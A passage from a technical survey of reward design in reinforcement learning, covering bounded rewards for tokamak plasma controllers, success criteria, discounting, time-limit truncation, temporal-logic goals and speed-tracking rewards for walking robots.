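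Tracey and colleagues first tested the two curves on an easy task, in which the plasma starts in the desired shape and the controller only has to keep it there. In simulation, the boundary error averaged over five training runs was 0.567 cm with the original curve and 0.201 cm with the tighter one. The original curve's plateau may partly explain the difference, since 0.567 cm is close to the 0.5 cm error below which that reward stops increasing. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the plateau, because the tighter curve is also steeper at errors of a centimetre and the runs with the original curve varied by about 0.2 cm either way.

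The researchers also tried starting training with a looser reward curve and gradually tightening it, but the result, 0.490 cm, was not a significant improvement. They attribute this to the algorithm's learned predictions of future rewards going out of date as the reward changes.

The snowflake was much harder because the controller had to move the plasma through a series of shapes before it could earn a high score. Here they changed the curve for the X-point positions.

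| Training | X-point error (cm) | Boundary error (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Original curve | 0.669 | 1.122 |
| Tighter curve from the start | 1.199 | 4.536 |
| Original curve, then tighter curve | 0.289 | 0.845 |
| Original curve, then more of the same | 0.541 | 0.723 |

Controllers trained on the tighter curve from the start typically failed to bring the second X-point into position. They received almost no reward for a misplaced X-point and little indication of which way to move it. The combining formula made this worse, because the near-zero X-point score outweighed any progress on the other objectives. Training in two stages avoided the problem and cut the X-point error by 57 per cent, though the last row shows that some of that gain came from the longer training. The two-stage controller's X-point error was 47 per cent lower than that of a controller trained for just as long on the original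 curve, and its boundary error was slightly, but not significantly, higher.

Results on the real machine were more mixed. On the easy task, tightening the curve had roughly halved the error in simulation, from 0.350 to 0.178 cm for the controllers later run on TCV. On TCV itself, the controller trained with the tighter curve did worse, with an error of 0.863 cm against 0.698 cm. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance was near the edge of the range covered in training and that this controller performed less well under those conditions. On the snowflake, the new controller had an X-point error of 1.74 cm, against 3.66 cm for the 2022 version, until the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the controller took over. Each of these TCV figures comes from a single discharge, and the snowflake comparison also includes other improvements to the training. The new snowflake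 controller's error in simulation was only 0.27 cm. When the errors in simulation and on the machine differ by more than a centimetre, rewarding the last few millimetres of accuracy in simulation does little to improve control of the real plasma. Tracey and colleagues conclude that the next gains must come from closing that gap.

### Similar rewards on other machines

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used the same curve on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They set the curve's good value at 0 and its bad value at 8 cm. They scored the boundary, the centre of the plasma and the X-point, and combined the three scores with $\alpha = -5$. An episode ended if an error exceeded 16 cm, by which point the score was below 0.006.

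The trained controllers earned 70 to 80 per cent of the maximum return, which the paper describes as strong performance. With good set to 0, earning the maximum requires zero error at every step, which sensor noise alone makes impossible. If every step earned the same reward, 70 to 80 per cent would correspond to an error of roughly 1.1 to 1.7 cm. The maximum therefore gives the designer a fixed scale, but does not show how much of the shortfall a better controller could eliminate.

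On the real DIII-D, the later controllers kept the boundary within 1.5 cm of its target and the centre within 1 cm. Errors in the X-point's height were larger, at about 4 cm. When an earlier controller ran on a plasma with stronger heating than its reference case, it held the centre in place but drove the coils with 15 per cent less total current, and the plasma's outer edge moved markedly closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues fixed this by changing the simulated plasmas. In the first round of training, the plasma cooled during each episode, while in the second its pressure stayed constant within an episode but varied between episodes. Because they were trained at many pressures, the controllers learned to cope with changes in heating.

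Xing and colleagues controlled only the plasma's height, and bounded the reward in a different way. If $Z_t$ is the vertical distance from the target at step $t$, the reward is the reduction in that distance since the previous step, $|Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t|$. Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(|Z_{t-1}| - |Z_t|\right) = |Z_0| - |Z_T| \le |Z_0|.$$

A controller's total reward can therefore never exceed the initial error, and moving the plasma up and down adds nothing to it. Without discounting, the total would depend only on the plasma's first and last positions, so drifting away and back would not reduce it. Discounting makes such drift reduce the total, because a later recovery is worth less than the earlier loss.

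On the EXL-50U tokamak, this controller typically held the plasma within 1 to 5 mm of its target, about as well as the conventional controller but with lower coil voltages. The reward has no term for voltage, so it does not explain the lower voltages. In one simulated test, the voltage was about a third lower than the conventional controller's, but the total error, with later errors weighted more heavily, was twice as large. Adding a correction for accumulated error brought that total below the conventional controller's.

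Some researchers do not use a curve. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (2026) evaluates controllers on a learned model of DIII-D by the plain distance between the plasma's state and its goal. The best possible value is zero, and the distance has no upper limit.

*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, 2026) applies a similar reward to the plasma's internal state in a simulated tokamak the size of ITER. The controller adjusts the plasma current, the heating power and the plasma's height to hit targets for stored thermal energy and the safety factor. The safety factor measures how tightly the magnetic field lines twist around the plasma, which affects its stability. The curve converts each error to a score, with the good point at 0 and the bad point at 200 megajoules for energy and 2.0 for the safety factor. The reward is the product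 of the two scores, and a failed step earns −1.

The controller brought both quantities within 5 per cent of their targets for 85 of 100 pairs of targets. Most of the failures came at high energy targets, usually with the energy within tolerance and the safety factor outside it. The choice of bad points accounts for this, because a 5 per cent error scores 0.85 at an energy target of 400 megajoules and 0.89 at a safety factor target of 3. Energy errors reduce the reward more, so training favoured energy when the controller could not meet both targets.

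In most of those failed runs, the current and the heating power both ended at their upper limits. Although the objective had a maximum, at a specified energy and safety factor, the controller used all the available power trying to reach it, like the more powerful heater in the earlier example.

### A comfortable reward for the wrong plasma

A bounded reward can also give a high score to a controller that has not learned the whole task. One of the tasks in Tracey and colleagues requires the controller to stretch a plasma, move it, and then *divert* it, which means pulling it off the wall so that its boundary runs through an X-point. During training the return climbed smoothly to about 80 out of 100 and then stayed there, usually for days, because the controller had learned everything except how to divert the plasma. Once it learned this, the return rose to nearly 100. Splitting the episode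 into three parts and practising them in parallel cut the time to reach a return of 96 from 40 hours to about 10.

The score here was still 80 out of 100 even though the hardest part of the task was missing. In a similar case from the same paper, a controller scored 98.5 on the task it was trained for and 84.7 when the researchers moved the target 10 cm down without retraining the controller. Its boundary error grew from 0.67 to 3.4 cm.

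Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, met the problem in a more severe form. They simulated the start of a discharge on EAST, a Chinese tokamak. The plasma begins small and round, leaning on the inner wall, and the controller has 1.2 seconds to raise its current and density, enlarge it and divert it with two X-points. It acts once a millisecond. For most errors $d$ the score is

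$$r = \frac{1}{1+(d/m)^2},$$

where $m$ is the error that earns one half (the paper calls it $\gamma$, which here already stands for the discount factor). The scores then go through the same combining formula, again with an exponent of −5, so that the controller cannot make up for one poor result with several good ones.

This curve falls off slowly, so it gives a usable signal even when the plasma is far from the target. But it is nearly flat close to the target, where an error of a tenth of $m$ scores 0.99. The margins were also wide. For the boundary, $m$ was 60 cm, but an episode ended when a boundary point was 20 cm off, so a controller could still score about 0.9 for shape just before the episode ended.

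With such a reward, a controller that never tries to divert the plasma is, in the paper's words, "rewarded comfortably for holding a stable limited plasma", meaning one that still touches the wall. Trying to divert the plasma risks losing it and ending the episode. Even a successful attempt introduces new errors for the X-points, which may be large at first. Small improvements to a controller that holds the plasma against the wall do not lead towards diverting it.

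Adishchev and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 1 to every step after the plasma has diverted, which raised the maximum reward per step from 1 to 2. Terrible tracking with a diverted plasma now gives at least as much reward as perfect tracking while the plasma still touches the wall. The reward per step is still bounded, but the total now also depends on when the plasma diverts. Each millisecond sooner adds 1, the same as a millisecond of perfect tracking.

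The trained controllers stretched the plasma much faster than scheduled. In three example runs, the plasma diverted after about 0.2 seconds with its height already 1.8 times its width, although the targets were not due to reach their final values until 0.6 seconds. Nearly every version of the controller did this. Adishchev and colleagues had intended the bonus to allow brief deviations from other targets, and they argue that a smooth, stable transition may need an unusual shape. An incentive to divert early would produce the same behaviour, so the shape alone does not show which explanation is right.

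The researchers tested the finished controller on 1,024 combinations of targets. It diverted the plasma, which was their criterion for success, in 86 per cent of them. It kept the plasma diverted for at least half a second in 67 per cent, and until the end in 58 per cent. Results were much worse at high target currents. Below 300 kA, the controller diverted nearly every plasma and kept about 73 per cent diverted to the end. Above 300 kA, it diverted 59 per cent and kept 28 per cent diverted to the end. They believe that many of the failures had targets that a plasma cannot reach without external heating, in which case no reward would have helped. X-point errors were around 8 cm, which they consider adequate for planning experiments but not for running the machine. One remedy they propose is tighter margins, which the snowflake results suggest introducing late in training.

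### Rewarding pressure under a risk threshold

Every reward so far has a target. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, wanted as much pressure as the plasma could safely take, because higher pressure means more fusion power. The danger is a tearing instability, in which the magnetic field lines break and reconnect, often causing a disruption. They trained a neural network on past DIII-D discharges to predict, 25 milliseconds ahead, both the pressure and the likelihood of tearing. The reward is

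$$R = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } T < k,\\ k - T & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\beta_N$ is the normalised pressure (pressure relative to the strength of the magnetic field and the plasma current), $T$ is the predicted likelihood of tearing, between 0 and 1, and $k$ is a threshold that the designer chooses.

The penalty in this reward is bounded. Since $T$ cannot exceed 1, the reward with $k = 0.5$ cannot fall below −0.5. The pressure term has no cap, so more pressure always increases the reward while the predicted risk stays below the threshold. By the definition in the previous section, this is an open-ended objective with a condition attached. At a normalised pressure of 2, crossing the threshold with a rise in predicted risk from 0.49 to 0.51 reduces the reward from 2 to −0.01.

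The trained controller behaved as the formula suggests. Seo and colleagues gave it 1,000 plasma states from past experiments, with the threshold $k$ set to 0.5. When the predicted risk was above the threshold, the controller chose actions that reduced the risk in 98.6 per cent of cases. When the risk was below the threshold, it raised the pressure in 90.7 per cent. A controller with a pressure target would have stopped raising the pressure once it reached the target.

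On DIII-D itself, this open-ended reward did better than a fixed target. A conventional controller that aimed for a normalised pressure of 2.3 lost the plasma to a tearing instability, while another that aimed for 1.7 ran safely. The learned controller with $k = 0.5$ kept the estimated risk just below the threshold until the planned end of the run, and achieved more pressure over time than the safe conventional run. The target of 2.3 was a bounded objective, but it did not prevent the instability because the plasma could not safely hold that pressure. However, the controllers differed in more than their objectives. The learned controller trained on risk predictions and could adjust the plasma's shape as well as the heating, and there was only one discharge of each kind.

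With the threshold at $k = 0.7$, the controller pushed the pressure harder early on and then ran at a risk of around 0.7, but the plasma survived. With $k = 0.2$, the most cautious setting, the plasma disrupted. The controller kept cutting the heating power to keep the risk low, until the power reached a minimum that the operators had set for other reasons. When a large instability approached, the controller could not cut the power any further. Its training had not included that minimum, so it had never learned to plan around it.

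These machines normally have limits outside the reward. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes PACMAN, a software framework for running learned controllers, in which lower-level programs may reject a controller's request for heating power if it exceeds configured limits. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026), a trade-press report, adds that PACMAN's final stage enforces hardware safety limits, including in an experiment where a reinforcement learning controller had full command of the heating. Such limits apply whatever reward the controller was trained on, but a controller trained without them can run into them at a bad moment, as the run with $k = 0.2$ illustrates.

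The predicted risk is an estimate, and Seo and colleagues calculate that a 10 per cent error in the measured electron density shifts it by about 20 per cent on average. A designer who sets a target pressure can choose one well away from danger, but a reward for more pressure drives the plasma up to the threshold, where an error in the estimate matters most.

The table sets out which parts of these rewards have limits.

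| Reward | Most that one step can earn | Worst that one step can earn | Where the maximum lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrave and colleagues | 0.01 | A large fixed penalty, on termination | All targets met, within the tolerance of each curve |
| Subbotin and colleagues | 1 | Just above 0 | Zero error in all three quantities |
| Xing and colleagues | The error at the previous step | No limit in the formula | At the target height |
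| Choi and colleagues | 1 | −1, for a failed step | Zero error in both quantities |
| Adishchev and colleagues | 2, including the bonus | Just above 0 | Every error zero, in a diverted plasma |
| Seo and colleagues | No limit in the formula | $k - 1$ | Nowhere, while the predicted risk is below $k$ |

Fusion researchers have more open-ended objectives in mind. Degrave and colleagues hope that learning systems with loosely specified goals will find plasma configurations that "maximize power production", and that designers will eventually optimise a reactor's plasma, coils and walls together for overall performance. However, all the controllers they tested on TCV tracked targets. A reactor's output can also be a target. According to Seo and colleagues, ITER's standard operating plan is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power, ten times the external heating power, for more than 300 seconds.

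## Success criteria, time limits and stopping

Most of the fusion controllers earned reward at each moment for being close to a target. Many other tasks have an end point, such as a robot reaching a door or a program winning a game. The designer of such a task must choose a *success criterion*, a test that each run passes or fails, and turn it into reward. Boutilier and colleagues ask whether their office robot's actions guarantee the goal, maximise some measure of the outcome, or reach the goal with sufficient probability while almost certainly avoiding disaster. A reward formula meant to express one of these aims can easily express another.

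### Four ways to write "done"

- *Reward on success.* The agent receives 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. Researchers call such a reward *sparse*.
- *Step penalty.* The agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal.
- *Shrinking bonus.* Success at step $k$ earns an amount that falls with $k$, such as $1 - k/200$.
- *Terminal state.* Reaching a certain state ends the episode, so no later reward counts. Designers usually combine this with one of the other three.

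A simulator can check for success directly, whereas a real robot may need a trained detector to recognise it.

If each run earns 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the average return without discounting equals the probability of success, as Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. However, an agent that never reaches the goal receives only zeros, which give it no information about what to change. Step penalties have the same problem, because all failed runs of the same length score the same. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) nevertheless used a constant step penalty to train several kinds of real robot from camera images, in experiments that took nearly 200 hours of robot time. Learning succeeded when the untrained policy reached the goal often enough by chance. Some of the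 resulting policies outperformed those trained with hand-designed guiding rewards, even on measures that suited those rewards.

The formulas trade speed against certainty differently. Suppose a robot can reach a door by a quick route of 50 steps that works 70 per cent of the time or a long route of 100 steps that always works. When the quick route fails, it fails at step 50.

| Reward | Quick route | Long route | Better score |
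|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on success, no discounting | 0.70 | 1 | Long |
| 1 on success, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.42 | 0.37 | Quick |
| $1 - k/200$ on success at step $k$ | 0.53 | 0.50 | Quick |
| −1 per step, failure ends the episode | −50 | −100 | Quick |
| −1 per step, a failed robot is stuck until step 500 | −185 | −100 | Long |

In the last row, the time limit determines the penalty for failure. If the limit were shorter than 217 steps, the quick route would be the better choice there too.

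The second row matters most in practice, because nearly every algorithm discounts. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that a discounting algorithm values success at step $k$ at $\gamma^k$ instead of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the quick route is worth $0.7 \times 0.99^{50} = 0.42$ and the long one $0.99^{100} = 0.37$. The algorithm therefore prefers the quick route, even though the long one is more likely to succeed and the designer specified a reward of 1 for any success.

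*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) explains that a discount factor $\gamma$ can be read as a chance of $1-\gamma$ at every step that something outside the agent's control ends the episode. On that reading, 0.42 and 0.37 are the robot's actual chances of reaching the door before someone switches it off. The quick route is then the right choice, though it is the wrong one if nobody is going to switch the robot off.

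A discount factor closer to 1 solves the problem in this example. When $\gamma$ is near 1, a route with success probability $p$ and length $k$ is worth roughly

$$p\,\bigl[1 - (1-\gamma)\,k\bigr],$$

so the probability dominates and the length acts as a tie-breaker. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the quick route is worth 0.67 and the long one 0.90. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, with a finite set of policies and a limit on episode length, some discount factor below 1 is always high enough. Above it, the best policy has the highest possible success rate and, among policies that share that rate, the shortest successful runs. The threshold depends on the task. For the two routes it is 0.993, which a designer could not work out without already knowing the routes. Ayoub and colleagues used the tie-breaking effect to train language models on mathematics problems, counting each word-like unit of reasoning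 as a step. The models' answers became substantially shorter without becoming less accurate.

### Reasons to delay and reasons to fail

Designers often add a small reward for every step, for example to encourage a walking robot to stay upright. As in the altered maze, this can give the agent a reason never to finish. Suppose the agent stands at the goal, where finishing earns a bonus $B$ and each step of waiting earns $r$. Finishing now is worth $B$, while waiting one step and then finishing is worth $r + \gamma B$. Waiting is better whenever

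$$r > (1-\gamma)\,B .$$

With a bonus of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, any reward above 0.01 per step makes waiting one more step better than taking the bonus now. The same is true at every later step, so the best policy waits forever.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, saw similar behaviour in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for each step it stays up. Trained without discounting or information about the time remaining, it learned to stay in place and collect the bonus. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) discusses agents that trace nerve fibres through brain scans. Because a longer trace collects more reward, these agents may loop inside the brain's white matter to avoid reaching the grey matter, where a trace should end. The best settings for most of these agents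 had unusually low discount factors, between 0.5 and 0.85. The paper suggests that low discount factors discourage looping, since turning away from the fibre reduces reward immediately and the gains come later.

Negative rewards create the opposite incentive. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on teaching cars to drive fast, shows how the Q-learning update changes when a collision ends the episode. The estimate for an action now moves towards

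$$r + \gamma\,(1-c)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the action causes a collision and 0 otherwise. A collision thus replaces everything that would have followed with zero. If the rest of the lap would have earned 20, crashing forfeits 20. If the rest of the lap would have cost 20 in step penalties, crashing saves 20, and a car with no other penalty for collisions does best to hit the nearest wall.

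A designer who uses step penalties therefore has to make failure worse than continuing. With a reward of −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted future penalties total at most 100, so a failure penalty above 100 is enough. Without discounting, a fixed penalty can be enough only if the episode length is limited. The large negative reward for ending a tokamak episode needs less careful tuning, because the controller's ordinary rewards are never negative and it already loses them when the episode stops.

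Some designers reduce later rewards after unsafe behaviour instead of ending the episode. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues the simulation after a safety violation but multiplies all later rewards by $e^{-\lambda c}$, where $c$ is the size of the violation. With $\lambda c = 0.1$, each violation reduces the value of later rewards by about a tenth. This method too deters violations only when the agent's expected total future reward is positive, because scaling down a negative total benefits the agent.

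### When the clock runs out

An episode can also end because it reaches a time limit. Most training setups have one, which lets the agent start afresh from many different situations. Researchers call this kind of ending *truncation*, and they call it *termination* when something in the task itself ends the episode. Treating one as the other changes what the agent learns.

Treating a time limit as a termination distorts value estimates because of *bootstrapping*, the practice of estimating the value of one state from the estimated value of the next. Suppose a thermostat earns 1 per step inside the comfort band, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and each training episode ends at midnight. A room that will stay comfortable indefinitely is worth 100. Halfway through the day, the algorithm correctly computes $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$. If it treats midnight as a termination, it assumes that nothing follows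 and computes 1. The room and the thermometer reading are the same in both cases, so the estimate ends up between 1 and 100, depending on how often the agent has reached midnight.

Pardo and colleagues distinguish two situations that need different fixes. If the task is to do as well as possible before a deadline, the agent should observe how much time is left. In one example game, the agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump once for a reward of 1, after which it receives −1 on every remaining step. The best policy is to jump on the final step, which an agent that cannot observe the time cannot do. In another example, a driver stuck behind a queue of cars receives a reward of 1 for reaching an exit in time. Staying in the queue gives a 50 per cent chance of moving up one place, while overtaking gives an 80 per cent chance but carries a 10 per cent risk of collision. An agent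 that could observe the time learned to adjust how much it overtook to the distance and time remaining.

If the time limit exists only for the convenience of training, the algorithm should go on counting the estimated future value when the clock stops the episode:

$$\text{target} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended,}\\ r + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time ran out,}\end{cases}$$

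where $\hat v(s')$ is the estimated value of the next state.

Hopper shows how much this choice matters. Given a 300-step limit and information about the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, and would have fallen had the run continued. Trained with the second repair on episodes of only 200 steps, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. By 2026 the distinction between termination and truncation was standard. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* describes it as usual practice, and the software library *rl-triton* (2026) uses a future value of zero after a termination and a supplied estimate after a truncation.

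How the algorithm treats a time limit affects whether the limit bounds the objective. For example, stopping "Survive as long as possible" at step 500 gives the objective a maximum only if the algorithm treats that step as a termination. If the algorithm treats it as a truncation, the agent learns to value survival beyond step 500, and the objective stays open-ended even though no training episode lasts longer than that.

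### Success criteria that no reward expresses

Each success criterion so far had at least one reward that expressed it. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) asked whether this is always so in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on how the agent reached the current state. Nearly all the rewards described so far are of this kind. In one notion of a task that they study, a *set of acceptable policies*, the designer divides all possible policies into good and bad, and a reward expresses the task if every good policy earns a higher return than every bad one.

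They prove that for some environments and some such sets, no Markov reward does this. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid should go all the way round an obstacle, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether it should step left depends on which way round it was already going, and its position does not record that.

A smaller example shows why no choice of reward values helps. A robot passes through two doorways in turn and can keep left or right at each. It should keep left at exactly one of them, but either will do. Let $a_L$ and $a_R$ be the rewards for left and right at the first doorway, and $b_L$ and $b_R$ the rewards at the second, with any discount already applied. The two acceptable policies earn $a_L + b_R$ and $a_R + b_L$. The two unacceptable ones earn $a_L + b_L$ and $a_R + b_R$. Each pair adds up to $a_L + a_R + b_L + b_R$, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more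 than the unacceptable ones.

In the version of the paper presented as *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues also estimate how common such cases are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that some were inexpressible under almost every condition they tried. The share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that decides, for a finite environment, whether a suitable reward exists and constructs one if it does. (The theorem does not hold for every environment, although Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate it that way. Where only one policy is possible, any reward will do.)

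The usual remedy is to give the agent more memory. If the state records what the robot did at the first doorway, the reward at the second can depend on it. A *reward machine* is a small program that does this systematically. It moves between a few internal states as events occur, and its current state determines the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a miner who earns 1 for bringing gold to a marketplace and 1.1 for bringing platinum, so the reward depends on what the miner picked up earlier. The apple-picking robot that must stop at ten needs its running count for the same reason.

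Memory does not help with every criterion. Suppose a designer wants the lowest possible risk of a crash and cares about reaching the goal only to choose between equally safe policies. A single reward has to set how much crash risk is acceptable for a better chance of arriving. If the reward is 1 for arriving and −1,000 for crashing, it favours a policy that raises the chance of arriving by 60 percentage points even if the chance of a crash rises by 0.05 percentage points. A larger penalty reduces the acceptable extra risk but never to zero. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which preferences require a reward made of two numbers, compared in order so that the second matters only when the first is tied.

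### Goals written in temporal logic

Some researchers replace the reward with a success criterion written in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its operators include F, for "eventually", and G, for "always". "F goal" requires the agent to reach the goal at some time, "G up" requires a pole to stay upright throughout, and "F G up" requires the pole to stay upright from some time onward. Each run either satisfies or violates the formula, and the agent should maximise the probability of satisfying it.

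A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) states the designer's goal exactly, but some formulas rule out a guarantee on learning. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that an algorithm can guarantee, after a number of trials fixed in advance, that its policy is very probably close to the best if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies the formula. This condition holds for "hold the room at 20 degrees for the next 96 steps", but not for "hold it at 20 degrees forever" or "reach 20 degrees eventually".

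Two unmarked buttons illustrate the proof. Each press of one button has a small probability $p$ of opening a door. Each press of the other has the same probability of locking it for good. Otherwise nothing happens. The goal is that the door eventually opens. Pressing the right button for long enough succeeds with certainty, and pressing the wrong one never does. Until the door opens or locks, however, the learner has no evidence about which button is which and can only guess. To keep the chance of an incorrect choice below $\delta$, it needs at least

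$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

presses. With $\delta = 0.1$, that is 16 presses if $p$ is 0.1, about 1,600 if $p$ is 0.001 and 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. The learner does not know $p$, so no number fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on this problem and found that the number of samples they needed rose steeply as $p$ fell.

A deadline removes the difficulty, because either the learner can find out which button is better or the difference is too small to matter. If the door has to open within 100 presses and $p$ is one in a million, even the right button succeeds only about once in 10,000 attempts, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the chance of success. Discounting has much the same effect because it makes the distant future unimportant, and algorithms for discounted rewards come with guarantees. But a discounted reward can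 rank policies differently from the original goal, as the two routes to the door showed. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no method of translating "reach this" or "never enter that" into discounted rewards, without knowing the environment's probabilities, can ensure that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is also nearly optimal for the goal.

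Later work obtains weaker guarantees. Yang and colleagues note that knowing the smallest probability in the environment would be enough, and Palasamudram and colleagues built an algorithm that guesses it. The guess starts at one half and halves at each stage, while the accuracy and confidence requirements tighten at the same rate. The guess eventually becomes low enough, and they prove that from some stage onwards the algorithm produces only optimal policies. The algorithm cannot detect when it has reached that stage, so an engineer who stops it at any given time has no guarantee that its current policy is optimal.

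### Rewarding the margin of success

A pass-or-fail criterion also has the problem that an agent receives only zeros when it starts learning. In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Krsmanović and Finkbeiner address this by measuring by how much a run passes or fails. They write the task as a tree whose leaves are simple requirements, such as coming within a metre of a target, and whose branches combine these into sequences, alternatives, repetitions or "at least three of these five". Every requirement has a margin, which is positive if the run satisfies it and negative if not. A robot that stops 0.4 metres from the target has a margin of 0.6, and one that stops 3 metres away has a margin of −2. The reward at each step is essentially the change in the margin for the whole tree, with extra penalties for breaking safety rules.

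As in the plasma-height reward on EXL-50U, the intermediate terms cancel. Apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state, a run's return is a score $U$, its discounted final margin minus any safety penalties. This leads to a bound on the probability of success. A failed run has $U$ of at most 0, and a successful one has $U$ of at most some maximum $U^*$, so the average of $U$ cannot exceed $U^*$ times the probability of success. Rearranging gives

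$$\Pr(\text{success}) \;\ge\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[U]}{U^*}.$$

If the maximum is 1 and a policy averages 0.8, it succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time.

The bound can be very loose. A policy that always succeeds with a margin of 0.1 averages 0.1, so the bound guarantees only a 10 per cent success rate. Another policy might succeed 60 per cent of the time with a margin of 1 and narrowly fail otherwise, for an average of about 0.6. Training therefore favours the less reliable policy. This happens because the margin keeps rising after the run has passed the test, so the policy is rewarded for exceeding a criterion it has already met. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner acknowledge this weakness and prove that it disappears when nothing in the environment is random, provided that success with a positive score is possible from the start.

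In the experiments, agents nevertheless learned far more from the margin than from a bare success reward. The table gives the share of test runs that satisfied the whole specification, averaged over 20 training runs. The behavior-tree method also trained agents on the parts of each task in stages.

| Task | 1 on success only | Margin reward, whole task at once | Behavior tree, in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
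| Grid: reach a target | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: two targets in order | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid: repeated patrol | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Grid: reach a target, avoid obstacles | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Open plane: reach a target | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open plane: reach a target, avoid hazards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

These are small simulated worlds, and calculating margins becomes expensive for long runs.

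### Counting only the best moment

Another way to guide a beginner is to reward closeness to the goal but count only the best moment of the run. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, replace the sum of rewards with

$$\max\{r_1,\; \gamma r_2,\; \gamma^2 r_3,\; \dots\}.$$

Maximising the largest single discounted reward, instead of the discounted sum, removes the reason to loiter near the goal. Suppose a spot near the goal earns 0.5 per step, and reaching the goal, ten steps away, earns 1 and ends the episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, staying at the spot for ever gives a discounted sum of 50, so an agent that maximises the sum never leaves. An agent that maximises the largest discounted reward goes to the goal, because it gets 0.5 by staying and about 0.9 by going.

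The agent has to remember its best reward so far, because that affects which risks are worth taking. In an example from the paper, an agent that has already earned 6 chooses between a riskier option, with an even chance of 12 or 0, and a safer one, with an even chance of 9 or 7. Because the agent keeps its best reward, the riskier option leaves it with 12 or 6, an average of 9, while the safer option averages 8. If it had earned nothing yet, the riskier option would average only 6, so the safer one would be better.

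Veviurko and colleagues tested the idea in mazes where only some of the cells on the way to the goal gave a reward. As these cells were placed further apart, standard algorithms more often settled in one of them. The versions that maximised the highest single reward in an episode learned to reach the goal at every spacing tested. On two simulated tasks in which a robot arm pushes or slides a puck to a target, the new version of one standard algorithm learned to succeed, while the original failed completely.

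Scoring an episode by its largest reward instead of the sum does not remove the effect of discounting. When the only reward is a 1 at the door, the largest reward and the sum are the same, so the quick route still scores higher, 0.42 to 0.37. Scoring by the largest reward also suits tasks that require reaching a state better than tasks that require holding one. A plasma controller trained this way would gain nothing by keeping the plasma in its target shape after first reaching it.

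## Rewards for walking and grasping robots

A walking robot usually has to keep a quantity such as its speed at a commanded value, so designers score most walking robots at every time step by how close they are to the target, much as fusion researchers score a plasma. A robot arm usually has to move an object to a place and release it, so designers score most arms by whether they finished the task.

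### Three curves for one speed error

Suppose an operator commands a four-legged robot to walk at a certain speed, and let $e$ be the gap between the commanded and actual speeds, in metres per second. Roboticists commonly turn $e$ into a score in one of three ways.

- *Quadratic cost:* $e^2$, the standard choice in control engineering.
- *Saturating cost:* $1-\exp(-e^2/2\sigma^2)$, the default in PILCO, a method that Deisenroth and Rasmussen introduced in 2011 for learning control tasks from very few trials.
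- *Exponential kernel:* $\exp(-e^2/\sigma^2)$, a reward instead of a cost, and the usual choice for legged robots.

The width $\sigma$ controls how sensitive the score is to tracking error (*Safe Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation via Combined Model and Learning-based Control*, 2026). *Kamino* (2026), a paper on a robot simulator, trains a pair of robot legs with a kernel of width 0.5 m/s. The table uses 0.5 in both formulas.

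| Error (m/s) | Quadratic cost | Saturating cost | Exponential kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.9997 | 0.0000001 |
| *Gain from cutting 2 to 1.9* | 0.39 | 0.0004 | 0.0000004 |
| *Gain from cutting 0.2 to 0.1* | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

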